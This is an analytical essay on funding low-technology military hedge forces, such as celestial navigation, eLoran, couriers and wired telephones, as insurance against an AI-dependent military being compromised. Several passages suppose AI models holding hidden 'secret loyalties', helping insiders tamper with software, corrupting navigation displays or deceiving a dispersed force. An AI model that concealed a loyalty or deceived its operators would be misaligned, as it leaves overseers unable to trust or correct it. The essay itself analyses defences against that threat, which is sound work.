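The figure does not account for the bombers being unavailable for other work. CBO lists the equivalent of five squadrons of twelve B-52s, so 20 aircraft would be a third of that number. The Air Force could hardly buy more, because the B-52 is no longer made, according to CBO. If it instead bought 20 new bombers of another type at an assumed $700 million each and kept them for 30 years, the purchase would cost about $467 million a year. If they cost as much to run as B-52s, the whole plan would come to about $2 billion a year.

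Replacing the bombers is therefore the plan's main expense, unless the computer work goes badly. If that work cost $500 million per aircraft instead of $50 million, protection alone would cost about $1.1 billion a year.

### What else the money would buy

The money could strengthen the main force instead. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* estimates that a defense against small drones at one base would cost $74 million to set up and $5 million a year to support. The equipment lasts about five years, so each base would cost about $20 million a year. ForkLog, an online news site, puts the Pentagon's existing budget for cyber operations at about $7.7 billion. The $1,000 price of a small attack drone in the table is an assumption.

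| Hedge | Yearly cost | Bases defended against drones | Ordinary shells | Small attack drones | Share of the cyber budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New National Guard brigade | $805 million | 41 | 268,000 | 805,000 | 10% |
| Protected bombers, with replacements | $2.0 billion | 103 | 677,000 | 2.0 million | 26% |
| New active brigade | $3.0 billion | 150 | 989,000 | 3.0 million | 39% |

More drones would help in many wars, but they would be no use as a hedge if the same compromise disabled them too. Ordinary shells would still work, as long as there were working guns and crews able to fire them.

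The earlier budget model gives a threshold for how useful each hedge must be to justify its cost. Each of the three costs less than half a per cent of military spending, far below the 5 per cent assumed before. If the main force has a 5 per cent chance of being wholly compromised, the National Guard brigade justifies its cost when having it in that emergency is worth at least about 2 per cent as much as having the full military. The threshold is about 6 per cent for the bombers and 8 or 9 per cent for the active brigade. Those values don't seem far-fetched for a loyal brigade near the capital during a coup, or for bombers that deter an attack.

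Cyber defence competes most directly with the hedge, because it reduces the risk that the hedge insures against. Good audits might cut that risk to 1 per cent, and each of these units would then have to be about five times as useful to justify its cost. But Schneier, in *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems*, expects that securing the military's systems will make everything it buys more expensive, "maybe a lot more expensive".

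## Older equipment and skills kept as insurance in peacetime

Governments would have to fund a hedge force for decades without needing it. Armed forces have kept old methods that long before, but often for reasons that had little to do with insurance. A replacement may cost too much, or nobody may get round to ordering one. Commanders may also distrust a new machine that still breaks down, and keep the old one only until the new one works reliably.

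One way to separate these motives is to ask what a military would do if it received a reliable replacement for free. A military that had kept the old equipment out of thrift or inertia would scrap it, while one that was hedging would keep paying to maintain it alongside the new. The clearest sign of a hedge is therefore an old method that a military maintains even though a newer one already works.

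### Three hours of celestial navigation

The US Naval Academy's decision to teach the sextant again meets this test, because the Navy had a working satellite system at the time.

An enemy can't jam celestial navigation, though clouds can prevent it. It requires a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables. At any moment a given star is directly above one point on the Earth, which the tables identify. The sextant measures the star's height above the horizon, and each degree short of overhead puts the ship another 60 nautical miles from that point. A star 60 degrees above the horizon is 30 degrees short of overhead, so the ship is somewhere on a circle with a radius of 1,800 nautical miles around the point. A second star gives another circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where they cross. A clock error of four seconds shifts the result by about one nautical mile at the equator.

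*U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) says the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 1998, while the Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), says 2006. Both are probably right, because *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* (Military Times, 2015) says the Academy cut the "full class" in the late 1990s, and some shorter lessons may have lasted until 2006. Teaching resumed in the summer of 2015, after a gap of nine or seventeen years, depending on which date is used. The Navy had already restored the training for ships' navigators in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*.

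The Navy plainly revived celestial navigation as insurance. An instructor quoted by Laursen said the Navy had dropped it because "computers are great", and that the problem was the lack of a backup. It is less clear what the Navy feared. Military Times gives the growing threat of cyberattack as the reason, but Arneson writes that cyber threats "aren't the most likely reason" for electronic navigation to fail, and lists worn-out systems, electrical faults and satellite malfunctions first. A star sight works whatever has happened to the electronics, so the Navy didn't have to settle the question.

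The new teaching was also modest, with third-year students receiving three hours of "celestial familiarization", including slides, homework and tests, inside a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, pointed out that the syllabus left out the core work of a celestial navigator. In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, Hagerott praises the Academy for now giving all its students basic instruction. But few people could fix a ship's position after three hours of lessons, and Arthur's review of skill retention suggests that most would have forgotten much of what they learned a year later.

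The three hours of lessons cost very little. If a year group has about 1,000 students and their time is valued at $63 an hour, the rate used earlier for a soldier, the lessons take up about $190,000 of student time a year. Some students get much more practice. The Academy's offshore sailing team navigates by the stars in a race to Bermuda, with GPS allowed only for the first 50 miles. Nearly 600 students a year also encounter the subject on summer training cruises. These voyages are useful tests of whether young officers can learn the method, but they don't test whether officers can use it under attack.

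Besides owning a fallback, a crew needs the habit of checking the main system against it. The minesweeper USS Guardian was lost on a reef in 2013, and Hagerott reports that the Navy's investigation blamed the crew's reliance on GPS and digital charts. The crew could have looked for shallow water, which is even simpler than using a sextant, but they didn't.

### The floppy disks

In 2014 the television programme *60 Minutes* showed the eight-inch floppy disks that American missile crews still used. The disks were part of the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which carries emergency messages, including launch orders, to nuclear forces. The system ran on a 1970s IBM computer.

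Officers said the age of US nuclear command equipment made it safe. In CBS News' *Inside America's missile fields*, Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missiles, said cyber engineers had studied the system a few years earlier and found it "extremely secure". "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran SACCS, said in 2019 in Insinna's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, a report on the retirement of the system's floppy disks.

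Security can't have been the original reason for keeping the computer, since the Air Force had used it for decades before the engineers' study. Defense One's *Nuclear arsenal finds security in 8-inch floppy disks* (2014) gives both security and the cost of modernisation as reasons the missile bases had hardly changed. When auditors criticised the system in 2016, a Pentagon spokeswoman said it was kept because "it still works", according to the public radio station WRVO (2016).

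In its budget requests, the U.S. Air Force said it began a replacement in fiscal year 2016 because the old equipment could no longer be repaired and spare parts were running out. *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2018) adds that new equipment "mitigates cybersecurity issues". The service told Congress this while its officers were telling reporters that the old system was secure because of its age.

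Both claims may be partly true. An attacker couldn't reach SACCS from the internet and would have had trouble finding anyone who knew the machine. But SACCS is a network, and Cason's *3-D printing solves maintenance issue* says the squadron supports 252 sites around the world. Insinna found that young Air Force programmers constantly rewrote its software, so the age of the hardware would offer little protection if a disloyal AI model helped them write it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that spare parts often came from eBay. An attacker might tamper with those parts, but would have to guess which ones the Air Force was about to buy.

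The system was cheap to run but slow to change. GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016) puts its funding at $5.6 million that year, for 175 users. At the time, the Pentagon planned to replace it fully by fiscal year 2020 for about $60 million. Two years later, the Air Force's budget showed about $86 million of development spending between fiscal years 2017 and 2023, with full operation in early 2022. The floppy disks were due to be removed by September 2017 but stayed in use until June 2019. Lonergan and Schneider suggested in 2023 that nuclear forces might keep floppy disks for security, but this system had stopped using them four years earlier.

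Keeping the old equipment running took unusual skills. Insinna describes repairers who spent hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire on a circuit board. Electronics technicians now usually throw a broken board away and plug in another, so the Air Force hired civilians for the work, some with more than ten years' experience. It judged that airmen would need years of training to match them. Simpler equipment had also decayed. The missile crews told CBS News that their telephones were "awful", because they often couldn't hear the other person and sometimes couldn't dial out.

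SACCS also doesn't qualify as a hedge because no modern system did the same daily job alongside it. The Air Force describes it as the primary "non-survivable" system, meaning that the service doesn't expect it to outlast a nuclear attack. The insurance in nuclear command was mostly equipment bought for that purpose. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives the example of a 1961 plan to launch a missile that would broadcast the attack order if leaders couldn't send it any other way. Flying command posts serve a similar purpose today.

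Whatever protection SACCS gained from its age was accidental. Nobody had made it a requirement, so nobody had to preserve it when money for a replacement arrived. The 2018 plan would have moved the Air Force's messages onto a system that the Navy had developed. This may well have been cheaper and easier to defend, but a flaw in the Navy's software could then have affected both services. Rossi recognised part of the problem. In Oakes's *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home*, he calls it "dangerous" to assume that his staff could run commercial equipment as they had run the old machine. The Air Force planned a round-the-clock security centre to watch over the new equipment.

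Much of the wider nuclear command system is still old. General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told senators in April that it rests on a Cold War design (Davis, 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). His technicians have been taking unused parts from a retired NASA Boeing 747 to keep the flying command posts in service. Cortino and Murphy attribute the delay in modernising to the shift towards counterterrorism after the Cold War, ageing infrastructure and divided responsibility for the systems, none of which is a decision to keep old equipment as a hedge. They also warn that nuclear communications are moving to "internet-like networks" that may not be proven under attack, although the system is supposed to withstand cyberattacks and deception by AI.

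### Loran and its successors

Loran was a radio-navigation network that the Allies first used in the Second World War. Its stations on land send pulses at fixed times, and a receiver on a ship measures the difference between their arrival times. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second. If one station's pulse arrives 100 millionths of a second before another's, after allowing for when each was sent, the ship is 30 kilometres closer to the first station. All the places where this is true form a curve on the map. A second pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the two curves cross.

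The United States closed its Loran stations in 2010, when GPS seemed to make them unnecessary. Hagerott thinks the Navy and Coast Guard may need to invest in older radio-navigation systems again, despite the cost. The leading candidate is eLoran, an enhanced version of Loran that can also distribute accurate time.

Ground-based radio navigation is harder to jam than GPS because its transmitters are closer to the receiver. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. A station 500 kilometres away is 40 times closer, so with equal transmitter power its signal would be roughly 1,600 times as strong (40 × 40), if the ground absorbed none of it. In *UK Armed Forces better protected with new jamming-proof navigation tech*, published in May 2026, the UK Ministry of Defence goes further, saying the signals "continue working even when jammed". A powerful enough jammer could presumably still drown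 them out, but it would be large and easy to find.

Britain has gone further with eLoran than any other Western country, according to *UK MOD moving on eLoran* (2026) from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation. The foundation campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has an interest in presenting the idea as gaining support. The Ministry of Defence has awarded a £6 million contract for a military version that troops could set up anywhere in the world, to be ready by April 2028. The project was still in its assessment phase in May 2026.

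A separate national system would serve power, communications and other essential services that depend on satellites for position or time. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *eLoran Programme* (2025) set out a first service by the start of 2028 and a full one by 2030. The department published the notice to invite comments from companies, and warned that its dates were not a firm commitment. It was still working out the business case, so the cost wasn't settled.

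South Korea is adding three eLoran stations because North Korea keeps interfering with GPS signals, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup* (2026). Elsewhere the idea is at an earlier stage. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal and three research projects at the European Space Agency. In the United States, campaigners were still looking for a programme to pay for a national backup in October, when RNTF's *US DOD's Fortress America Program* (2026) suggested using a Pentagon programme.

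These count as hedges by the test used here because governments are paying for them while GPS works. But they aren't a return to old equipment. A British expert quoted in Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) compares the difference between wartime Loran and eLoran to that between a 1955 television and an ultra-high-definition one. eLoran is valuable because it fails for different reasons than satellites do.

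eLoran is a good hedge against jamming but a less certain one against AI compromise. If a ship feeds both GPS and eLoran into one navigation computer, and somebody has corrupted that computer, it can display the same false position for both. A separate eLoran receiver with its own screen would let the crew notice that the two positions disagreed, provided the two receivers didn't share software.

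### Sails and reactor crews

Hagerott takes the precedent of warships with both sails and steam engines from the historian Elting Morison. Hagerott writes that navies delayed buying fast steamships in favour of these hybrids, which were more resilient and reliable.

Steam warships carried sails partly as insurance against engine failure. Sails also saved coal, which a ship far from port might have been unable to replace, but they took up space and needed a crew large enough to handle them. Navies gave them up as engines improved and coal became easier to find, which suggests they had mainly distrusted early engines. A navy guarding against a threat that better engines couldn't remove, such as an enemy able to stop every engine at once, would have had reason to keep its sails.

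This precedent applies to AI if the worry is that current models make too many mistakes. In that case, it makes sense to keep older methods until the models improve, as navies did with sails. The precedent applies less well to secret loyalties, because a more capable model would do its ordinary work better and could also hide a loyalty better. A military that retired its manual methods once AI became reliable would give them up just as that danger grew.

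Hagerott's other naval example is Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Rickover chose expensive, highly trained crews over a reactor system that would have saved labour by relying more on computers. These crews ran the main system every day, so they were not an old method kept as a spare. Rickover also had more reason to fear a reactor accident than an enemy compromising the controls.

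Hagerott thinks the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 proved Rickover right. The example is awkward because the operators had disabled automatic safety systems to carry out a test. The accident supports training crews well, but it doesn't show that people are safer than automation. Hagerott is also a former naval nuclear engineer, so he is praising the tradition that trained him. The American Navy's own reactors would offer better evidence, though even a good record there wouldn't separate the crews' contribution from that of careful design.

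Supporters of low technology also cite reports that Russia went back to typewriters for some sensitive documents after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance in 2013. Hagerott mentions these reports but says their truth may be in doubt. Even if they are accurate, the purpose was to keep secrets, as it had been when the Soviets replaced electric typewriters with manual ones. Russia could type these documents and still depend on computers to command its forces.

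### Which precedents were hedges

The table sorts the cases by the reason that best explains them.

| Case | Main motive | Failure feared | Known cost | Use or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celestial navigation at the Naval Academy | Insurance | Loss of electronic navigation, from any cause | About $190,000 of students' time a year | Ocean races and training cruises |
| Floppy-disk nuclear computers | Thrift and inertia, with security as a later justification | Hacking, in the later justification | $5.6 million in fiscal year 2016 | Daily use, but no public test against an attacker |
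| British eLoran | Insurance | Jamming or loss of satellites | £6 million for the military version | Not yet in service |
| Sails on steam warships | Distrust of early engines, and saving coal | Engine failure or lack of coal | Space and extra crew | Regular use |
| Rickover's reactor crews | Distrust of labour-saving automation | Reactor accident | Longer training and more people | Daily use |

Only two of the five examples are clearly hedges, and both deal mainly with navigation. Neither gives a military a way to fight after its main force has failed. They are precedents for manual fallbacks and varied technology, but they offer little support for the idea that a peacetime government would pay for whole combat units as insurance.

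### Whether skills outlast equipment

One would expect skills to survive more easily than machines, because a navy can revive a subject with a textbook and a few teachers. Celestial navigation partly supports this. The Academy needed no new factory to revive it, and the Navy had restored the training for its navigators four years earlier. The US Army never gave up the equivalent skill on land, and Hagerott notes that its officer candidates still have to find their way without GPS. British eLoran, by contrast, needs at least two years for the military version and about five years from the first notice to a full national service.

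The nuclear message system's computer core, by contrast, ran for more than 40 years, while the people who could repair it became very hard to replace. Repair skills of this kind require a machine to practise on, whereas anyone can still practise navigating by the stars. A military that scrapped the equipment and kept the manuals would soon have nobody who could repair a similar machine. The Academy's experience also shows that a skill can return in name while most of its content stays lost.

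The methods in everyday use lasted best. Sailors kept their skill with sails because they used them on ordinary voyages, and reactor crews practise whenever their ship is under way. A routine peacetime job might keep a hedge unit in practice in the same way. But the job would also give commanders a reason to modernise the unit, as the Air Force did with SACCS, and each improvement in efficiency could make it more like the systems it is meant to back up.

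### Cutting a hedge and restoring it later

Governments seem to cut hedges when a threat looks remote. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation while the United States controlled the navigation satellites and no enemy seemed able to interfere with them. Backups for nuclear command were also cut after the Cold War, when attention moved elsewhere. By contrast, South Korea, where North Korean jamming makes the danger hard to forget, is adding ground-based navigation stations.

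There is weaker evidence that restoring a hedge costs more than keeping it. The revived teaching of celestial navigation cost less than the original because the Academy restored only a small part of it. For nuclear command, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an estimate of $154 billion for 2025 to 2034, but this includes ordinary running costs and improvements that were due anyway, so it doesn't show how much the years of delay added.

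Closing a hedge for a time can save money even when rebuilding it is expensive. In an invented example, a navigation network costs £5 million a year to run and £50 million to rebuild. A government that closes it for 15 years saves £75 million in running costs and then spends £50 million to rebuild it, a net saving of £25 million.

If rebuilding takes another five years, the country has no backup for 20 years. With a 1 per cent chance each year of an emergency that requires one, the chance of at least one such emergency in that time is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). The £25 million saving is worthwhile only if lacking the network in an emergency would cost less than about £140 million on average.

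Delay is more dangerous for a hedge against AI compromise than for one against jamming. South Korea could see that North Korea was interfering with GPS, and it had time to build a backup. A secret loyalty in an AI system might give no such warning, and a government that planned to restore its manual units once the threat was clear would then start years too late.

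## How low-technology forces have fared in war

A military that has maintained an old method for decades can't know in peacetime whether it will work in an emergency. Some armed forces have had to rely on older missiles, messengers or wired telephones against better-equipped enemies, and a few of them did surprisingly well.

### An old missile and a stealth aircraft

On 27 March 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air war over Kosovo, a Serbian battery shot down an American F-117, the first stealth aircraft lost in combat. The battery used the SA-3 with its original analogue radar. Its commander, Zoltán Dani, had drilled his crew to work fast and transmit as little as possible.

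A stealth aircraft's shape and coating reflect little of a short radar wave back to the receiver. They work less well against waves several metres long, which Dani's vintage surveillance radar used. That radar could follow an F-117 from about 25 kilometres away, but with an error of several hundred metres, so the crew needed a second, more precise radar to guide a missile. Switching on the second radar was dangerous because NATO aircraft carried HARMs, missiles that home in on radar transmissions. A HARM fired from 40 kilometres away at twice the speed of sound arrives in about a minute, so Dani allowed two transmissions of 20 seconds each, after which the crew had to pack up and drive to another site.

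That night the first two transmissions failed to get a fix on the target, and Dani broke his own rule by ordering a third. Spies near NATO's bases in Italy had told the Serbs that NATO's radar-hunting aircraft were not flying. The National Interest's *How America's F-117 Stealth Fighter Was Blown Out of the Sky* reports that other members of the battery dispute how much credit he deserves. Dani at first claimed that he had replaced parts of the surveillance radar to help it detect stealth aircraft, but later admitted that he hadn't.

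NATO's mistakes also helped. In his RAND study of the air war, Benjamin Lambeth lists several that critics have alleged: the F-117s had flown much the same route four nights in a row, the nearest jamming aircraft was 80 to 100 miles away, and commanders had recalled the fighters that might have deterred the battery from transmitting. He also cites press reports that Air Force investigators thought the SA-3 was not in its normal radar-guided mode, which is hard to reconcile with Dani's account.

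In the 78-day campaign, the Serbs fired more than 800 missiles of all types and shot down only two aircraft, one of them a stealth aircraft. That is about one aircraft for every 400 missiles, while the makers of the analogue SA-3 advertise one hit for every two missiles. Crews fired most of the missiles from fixed sites without radar guidance, because guiding them meant keeping the radar transmitting.

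But the air defences survived. NATO fired at least 743 HARMs, yet by the last week of the war it could confirm the destruction of only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. The remaining guns and shoulder-fired missiles kept NATO's fighters above 15,000 feet for most of the war. Lambeth thinks the Serbs were able to hide their batteries because NATO was having little success against their army. If soldiers had been dying in large numbers, in his view, their generals would have insisted that the batteries fight.

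The Serbian system was also more advanced than the story suggests. Buried landlines and underground command posts connected radars in the north to weapons in the south, so a battery could receive warnings without using its own radar. American specialists reportedly broke into this network and put false targets into its computers. A hedge force built the same way would be hard to bomb, but an AI that got into its computers could still deceive it.

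### Iraq's radars and tanks

Eight years earlier, Iraq had faced much the same enemy, armed with missiles similar to Serbia's, and had done far worse. According to Lambeth, American and allied sensors recorded nearly 100 radar transmissions from Iraqi air defences in the first four hours of the 1991 Gulf War. The attackers fired more than 500 HARMs in the first day. By the sixth day Iraqi transmissions had fallen by 95 per cent, and allied aircraft moved on to destroying the silent batteries with bombs.

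The Serbs also kept their radars quiet, but they did so from the start, whereas the Iraqis did so only after attacks by HARM anti-radar missiles. The Serbs had also already moved their missiles out of nearly all their known garrisons. The Iraqis learned from the attacks, and Lambeth traces the tactics that later frustrated NATO over Serbia to the no-fly zones that American aircraft patrolled over Iraq in the 1990s.

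Iraq's ground forces had few places to hide. Many sat in open desert, where a tank stays warm longer than the sand around it and shows up on an infrared sensor after dark. The Iraqi mistakes that Biddle studied made them more vulnerable. The ground war lasted about 100 hours. Iraq's mobile Scud launchers did much better by hiding and moving between launches. The US Air Force's own survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any of them.

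Iraq's defeat is weak evidence against low technology itself. Lambeth describes the country's air defences as highly networked, and Baghdad's were denser than any other city's except Moscow's. The defeat mainly shows that older equipment does not protect crews who use it in the way the enemy expects.

### Couriers against a fleet

In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper sent his most sensitive orders by courier and sank much of a simulated American fleet. He commanded the "Red" side, a Gulf state resembling Iran or Iraq. The "Blue" side represented an American force in 2007 and was trying out new ideas about fast, networked warfare. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015).

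Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept anything electronic. In his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), he describes using couriers for the most sensitive messages and flashing lights from control towers to direct aircraft without radio. His forces still used electronics for urgent tactical messages and routine administration. He relied heavily on subordinates who knew one another well and could act on a general order. The staff who scripted the exercise's intelligence expected Red to switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its main links, and only detailed briefings changed their minds.

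When a Blue carrier group entered the Gulf, Red struck first. It fired missiles from the shore, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. Zenko counts 19 ships sunk, and Van Riper told him it took five or ten minutes. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002), which drew on leaks, adds that a code word in the radio call to prayer signaled the boats.

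The controllers then refloated the ships, because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. According to Van Riper, the official ruling was that only four ships had been sunk, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship.

The original result may not have been realistic either. Van Riper concedes that the simulation wrongly prevented some of Blue's defensive missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. When a retired naval officer removed every hit by air-launched missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. But Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a sceptical blog post, cites an interview in which generals who took part described two problems that were more serious. The controllers had turned off the model of the fleet's defences because it kept firing at airliners, and the software had moved the simulated ships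 close to shore to match the positions of real ones. The blogger couldn't establish which account is true. He had also heard that the simulated messengers travelled at the speed of radio, which would remove their main drawback.

Other rules favoured Blue. Red could not attack Blue's forces on their way to the Gulf, start major attacks at night or use its chemical weapons, and Blue had equipment that did not yet exist, such as an airborne laser. From 29 July the exercise's director gave Red's orders directly, and Van Riper stepped down as commander. Senior officers denied that anybody had rigged the exercise, but Joint Forces Command, which ran it, later acknowledged that "the end state was scripted". According to the National Security Archive (2024), Van Riper's report prompted internal warnings about low-tech warfare. The Pentagon released the report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher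 at the archive had requested it.

The sinking of the fleet is therefore poor evidence about ships and missiles, but the exercise offers slightly better evidence about hiding a headquarters. Van Riper writes that Blue's surveillance could not find the Red commander in the simulation, so from 5 August the controllers scripted his location every day until a raid killed him on 9 August.

Couriers also slow an army down. According to the U.S. Naval Institute commentary, they suit a planned attack, because a commander can hand out orders in advance, but not one that has to change once it is under way. If a unit is 30 kilometres from headquarters, sending a question by motorcycle at an average of 60 kilometres an hour and getting an answer back takes an hour. A warship at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres in that time. The Taliban switched to messengers in 2001 after realising that their radios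 were insecure, and they still lost within weeks.

### Wired telephones in Gaza and Ukraine

Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that ruled Gaza, seems to have planned its attack of 7 October 2023 partly over wired telephones. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, two unnamed sources said that a small cell had used telephone lines in the tunnels under Gaza for two years and avoided computers and mobile phones. They said the cell called on hundreds of other fighters only when the attack was due. The Irish Times' *Word of mouth, a sudden dawning, and a deadly Hamas attack* (2023) quotes a source close to Hamas as saying that a "very tight circle" of people knew. Israeli sources told the paper that the planning took 12 to 18 months, not two years.

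The wired telephones only partly explain why the attack surprised Israel. Hamas also trained above ground, where Israel could see it. ThePrint reports that the Israelis thought this training was routine, and that they had already found a similar wired system in the West Bank city of Jenin that summer. Hamas used digital technology too. Israel Hayom's *The road to Oct 7* (2024) describes a large cyber team that broke into Israeli soldiers' phones through fake apps and kept its servers in the tunnels. Hamas got much of the intelligence that made the attack work by hacking, and used the wired telephones to keep its plans secret.

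Ukrainian soldiers have used wired telephones to talk between trenches and command posts. A Soviet-era field telephone runs on a battery and a hand crank and sends no radio signal for Russian receivers to locate. But shells and vehicles cut the wire, and somebody has to go out and mend it. An enemy close by may also be able to listen. In the First World War, armies often used a single wire and let the current return through the ground, where the other side picked it up. A second wire largely prevents this, but it doubles the length of wire to lay. Field telephones therefore work best on a front that hardly moves.

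They are also a small part of how Ukraine communicates. *1+1 ≠ 2*, an essay that argues for keeping analogue skills, describes how the Ukrainians responded to attacks on their power grid and networks. They brought in generators and solar panels. When they lost one digital network, they mostly used several others, turning to mobile phones, chat groups and Starlink satellite terminals.

The fibre-optic drones that Russia and Ukraine both fly fall somewhere in between. They have no radio link to jam or to trace back to the pilot. Russia used them heavily in its Kursk region from 2024, where they helped to cut the roads supplying Ukrainian troops. But the drones and their controls are full of digital electronics, and the fibre does little to stop a supplier from tampering with the software. A supplier could disable thousands of drones this way, much as Mossad sabotaged Hezbollah's pagers.

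### Russia's open radios

Simple radios did Russia considerable harm when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many of its units were short of working encrypted radios and used unencrypted analogue ones, including cheap commercial models. Anyone in range with a suitable receiver could listen, and Ukrainian soldiers, journalists and hobbyists did. Some Ukrainians also broke into the conversations or played music over them.

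An open radio reveals its position as well as its user's words. Two receivers each measure the direction of its signal, and the transmitter is where the two lines cross. If the receivers are ten kilometres away and each is wrong by two degrees, the estimate will typically be out by a few hundred metres, which is close enough for a drone to start searching. Encryption hides only the words, so even a good digital radio is safest when its user says little.

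The radios were only one of the invasion's problems. Russia attacked along several routes at once, expected little resistance and ran short of fuel and supplies. Its soldiers were also moving through unfamiliar country, where they couldn't lay telephone wire as they advanced and had to keep asking for instructions. The case still counts against simply preferring analogue equipment, because the digital alternative would have been more secure. A hedge force that replaced encrypted data links with open voice radio would have the same weakness, and AI can now transcribe and translate far more intercepted speech than human listeners could.

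### Iran's dispersed command

To prepare for American bombing, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, reorganised in the 2000s into provincial commands that could each keep fighting if they lost contact with Tehran. Iranian officers call this a mosaic defence. The term describes how the units are organised, not their equipment, which includes ballistic missiles and drones full of electronics.

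On the first night of its June 2025 attack on Iran, Israel killed the chief of Iran's general staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, but Iran still fired ballistic missiles at Israel that evening. Iran could evidently replace its commanders quickly, but it couldn't hide the replacements. A few days later, Israel killed the general who had just taken over Iran's wartime headquarters.

The 38-day American campaign of 2026 was much longer, and there seems to be no reliable public count of which headquarters, launchers and provincial commands survived it. Kane and Chaudhry's strike totals come from the Pentagon and count American strikes, which can be a poor guide to losses. NATO fired 743 HARMs in 1999, but Serbia did not lose most of its missile batteries. AI adds another uncertainty, since Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside Maven can say how many of its identifications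 during the campaign were correct.

The campaign's length shows that the Americans still had targets they wanted to hit after the first few days. These could have been working command posts, but they could also have been factories or abandoned buildings. When a headquarters stops transmitting, it may have been destroyed or its staff may be hiding, and it is hard to tell which from the air. Iran's own claims are also unreliable, because a government under attack has an incentive to say that its commanders are still in control. Until better evidence appears, Iran shouldn't be counted as either a success or a failure.

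### Defences planned for an invasion that never came

Hamas and the Serbs adapted to an enemy with better equipment. During the Cold War, Switzerland and Yugoslavia designed their defences in advance around large numbers of lightly equipped people. These two defences are the closest real cases to a low-technology force that a state built on purpose.

Switzerland could mobilise more than 600,000 soldiers from a population of about six million, and most kept their rifles at home. Engineers prepared bridges, tunnels and mountain roads for demolition at thousands of places, and the army dug artillery and aircraft shelters into the Alps. It kept carrier pigeons until the 1990s. The aim was to persuade an invader that taking the country would not be worth the losses. The Swiss added supersonic fighters and, from 1970, a computerised radar network to this low-technology base.

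Yugoslavia built its defence system after the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The regular federal army was meant to slow an invader's tanks. Meanwhile, Territorial Defence units, organised by the republics and often based in towns and factories, would fight on from the hills with light weapons, as Yugoslav partisans had done in the Second World War. These units did not depend on the capital to function.

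Both countries also prepared for false orders. In 1940 the Swiss army told its soldiers to treat any report that the government had given up as enemy propaganda, and the Yugoslav constitution of 1974 barred anyone from signing a surrender. Such rules cost nothing and protect against a forged voice or a captured headquarters, but they could also keep people fighting after a real and sensible decision to stop.

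Neither defence ever faced the invasion it was designed for. Nobody attacked Switzerland, but it is impossible to say how much the bunkers contributed to that, because the country was also neutral and a Soviet army would have had to cross Austria or West Germany to reach it. The Soviet Union never invaded Yugoslavia either, perhaps partly because of the Territorial Defence and partly because a war there might have drawn in the West.

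The Yugoslav units eventually fought their own federal army, which had begun confiscating their weapons in 1990 as the country was breaking up. Slovenia kept some of the weapons, and when it declared independence in June 1991, its territorial units blocked roads and surrounded barracks. After ten days and fewer than 100 deaths, the federal army agreed to stop fighting, and it left Slovenia within months.

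This is probably the closest precedent for a light, dispersed force resisting its own country's main army, and the force won. But Serbia's leaders had little interest in keeping Slovenia, where few Serbs lived, and many of the federal army's conscripts surrendered or deserted, which autonomous weapons under a plotter's control would not do. Elsewhere in Yugoslavia, territorial units and their weapons ended up on different sides of much longer and bloodier wars.

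### Conditions for success

The table compares the clearer cases by the circumstances in which each force fought.

| Force | Attack or defence | Time | Communications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian air defences, 1999 | Defended hilly home ground | Could wait for the bombing to end | Buried lines and brief radar use | Many batteries survived but shot down only two aircraft |
| Red side, Millennium Challenge 2002 | One planned strike from its own coast | Chose the moment | Couriers, lights and some electronics | Sank a fleet under disputed rules |
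| Hamas, 2023 | One planned attack from its own territory | A year or more to prepare | Wired telephones and word of mouth | Achieved surprise, then faced a long war |
| Slovenian units, 1991 | Defended home ground | Ten days | Local commanders who could act alone | The federal army withdrew |
| Iraq, 1991 | Defended mostly open desert | Under heavy attack at once | Frequent radar use at first | Lost quickly |
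| Russian units, 2022 | Attacked on foreign ground | Needed a quick victory | Open radios | Suffered heavy losses and failed to take Kyiv |

Defending helped but wasn't enough on its own, since Iraq also defended. The two successful attacks were single blows that commanders could plan in detail and launch with one signal. None of these cases shows a low-technology force manoeuvring successfully for weeks against an enemy with better communications. That fits both the Naval Institute commentary's point about couriers and Biddle's account of how much cover matters.

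The Taliban's success depended heavily on time. They lost in weeks in 2001 and retook Afghanistan twenty years later, after fighting with simple weapons for most of that period. *1+1 ≠ 2* singles out the homemade roadside bomb, which forced Western armies to give up much of the initiative on the ground and redesign their vehicles. It argues that these bombs worked in combination with patience, clear political goals and a willingness to accept deaths. A democracy might not accept as many deaths, and its hedge force might not have twenty years to win.

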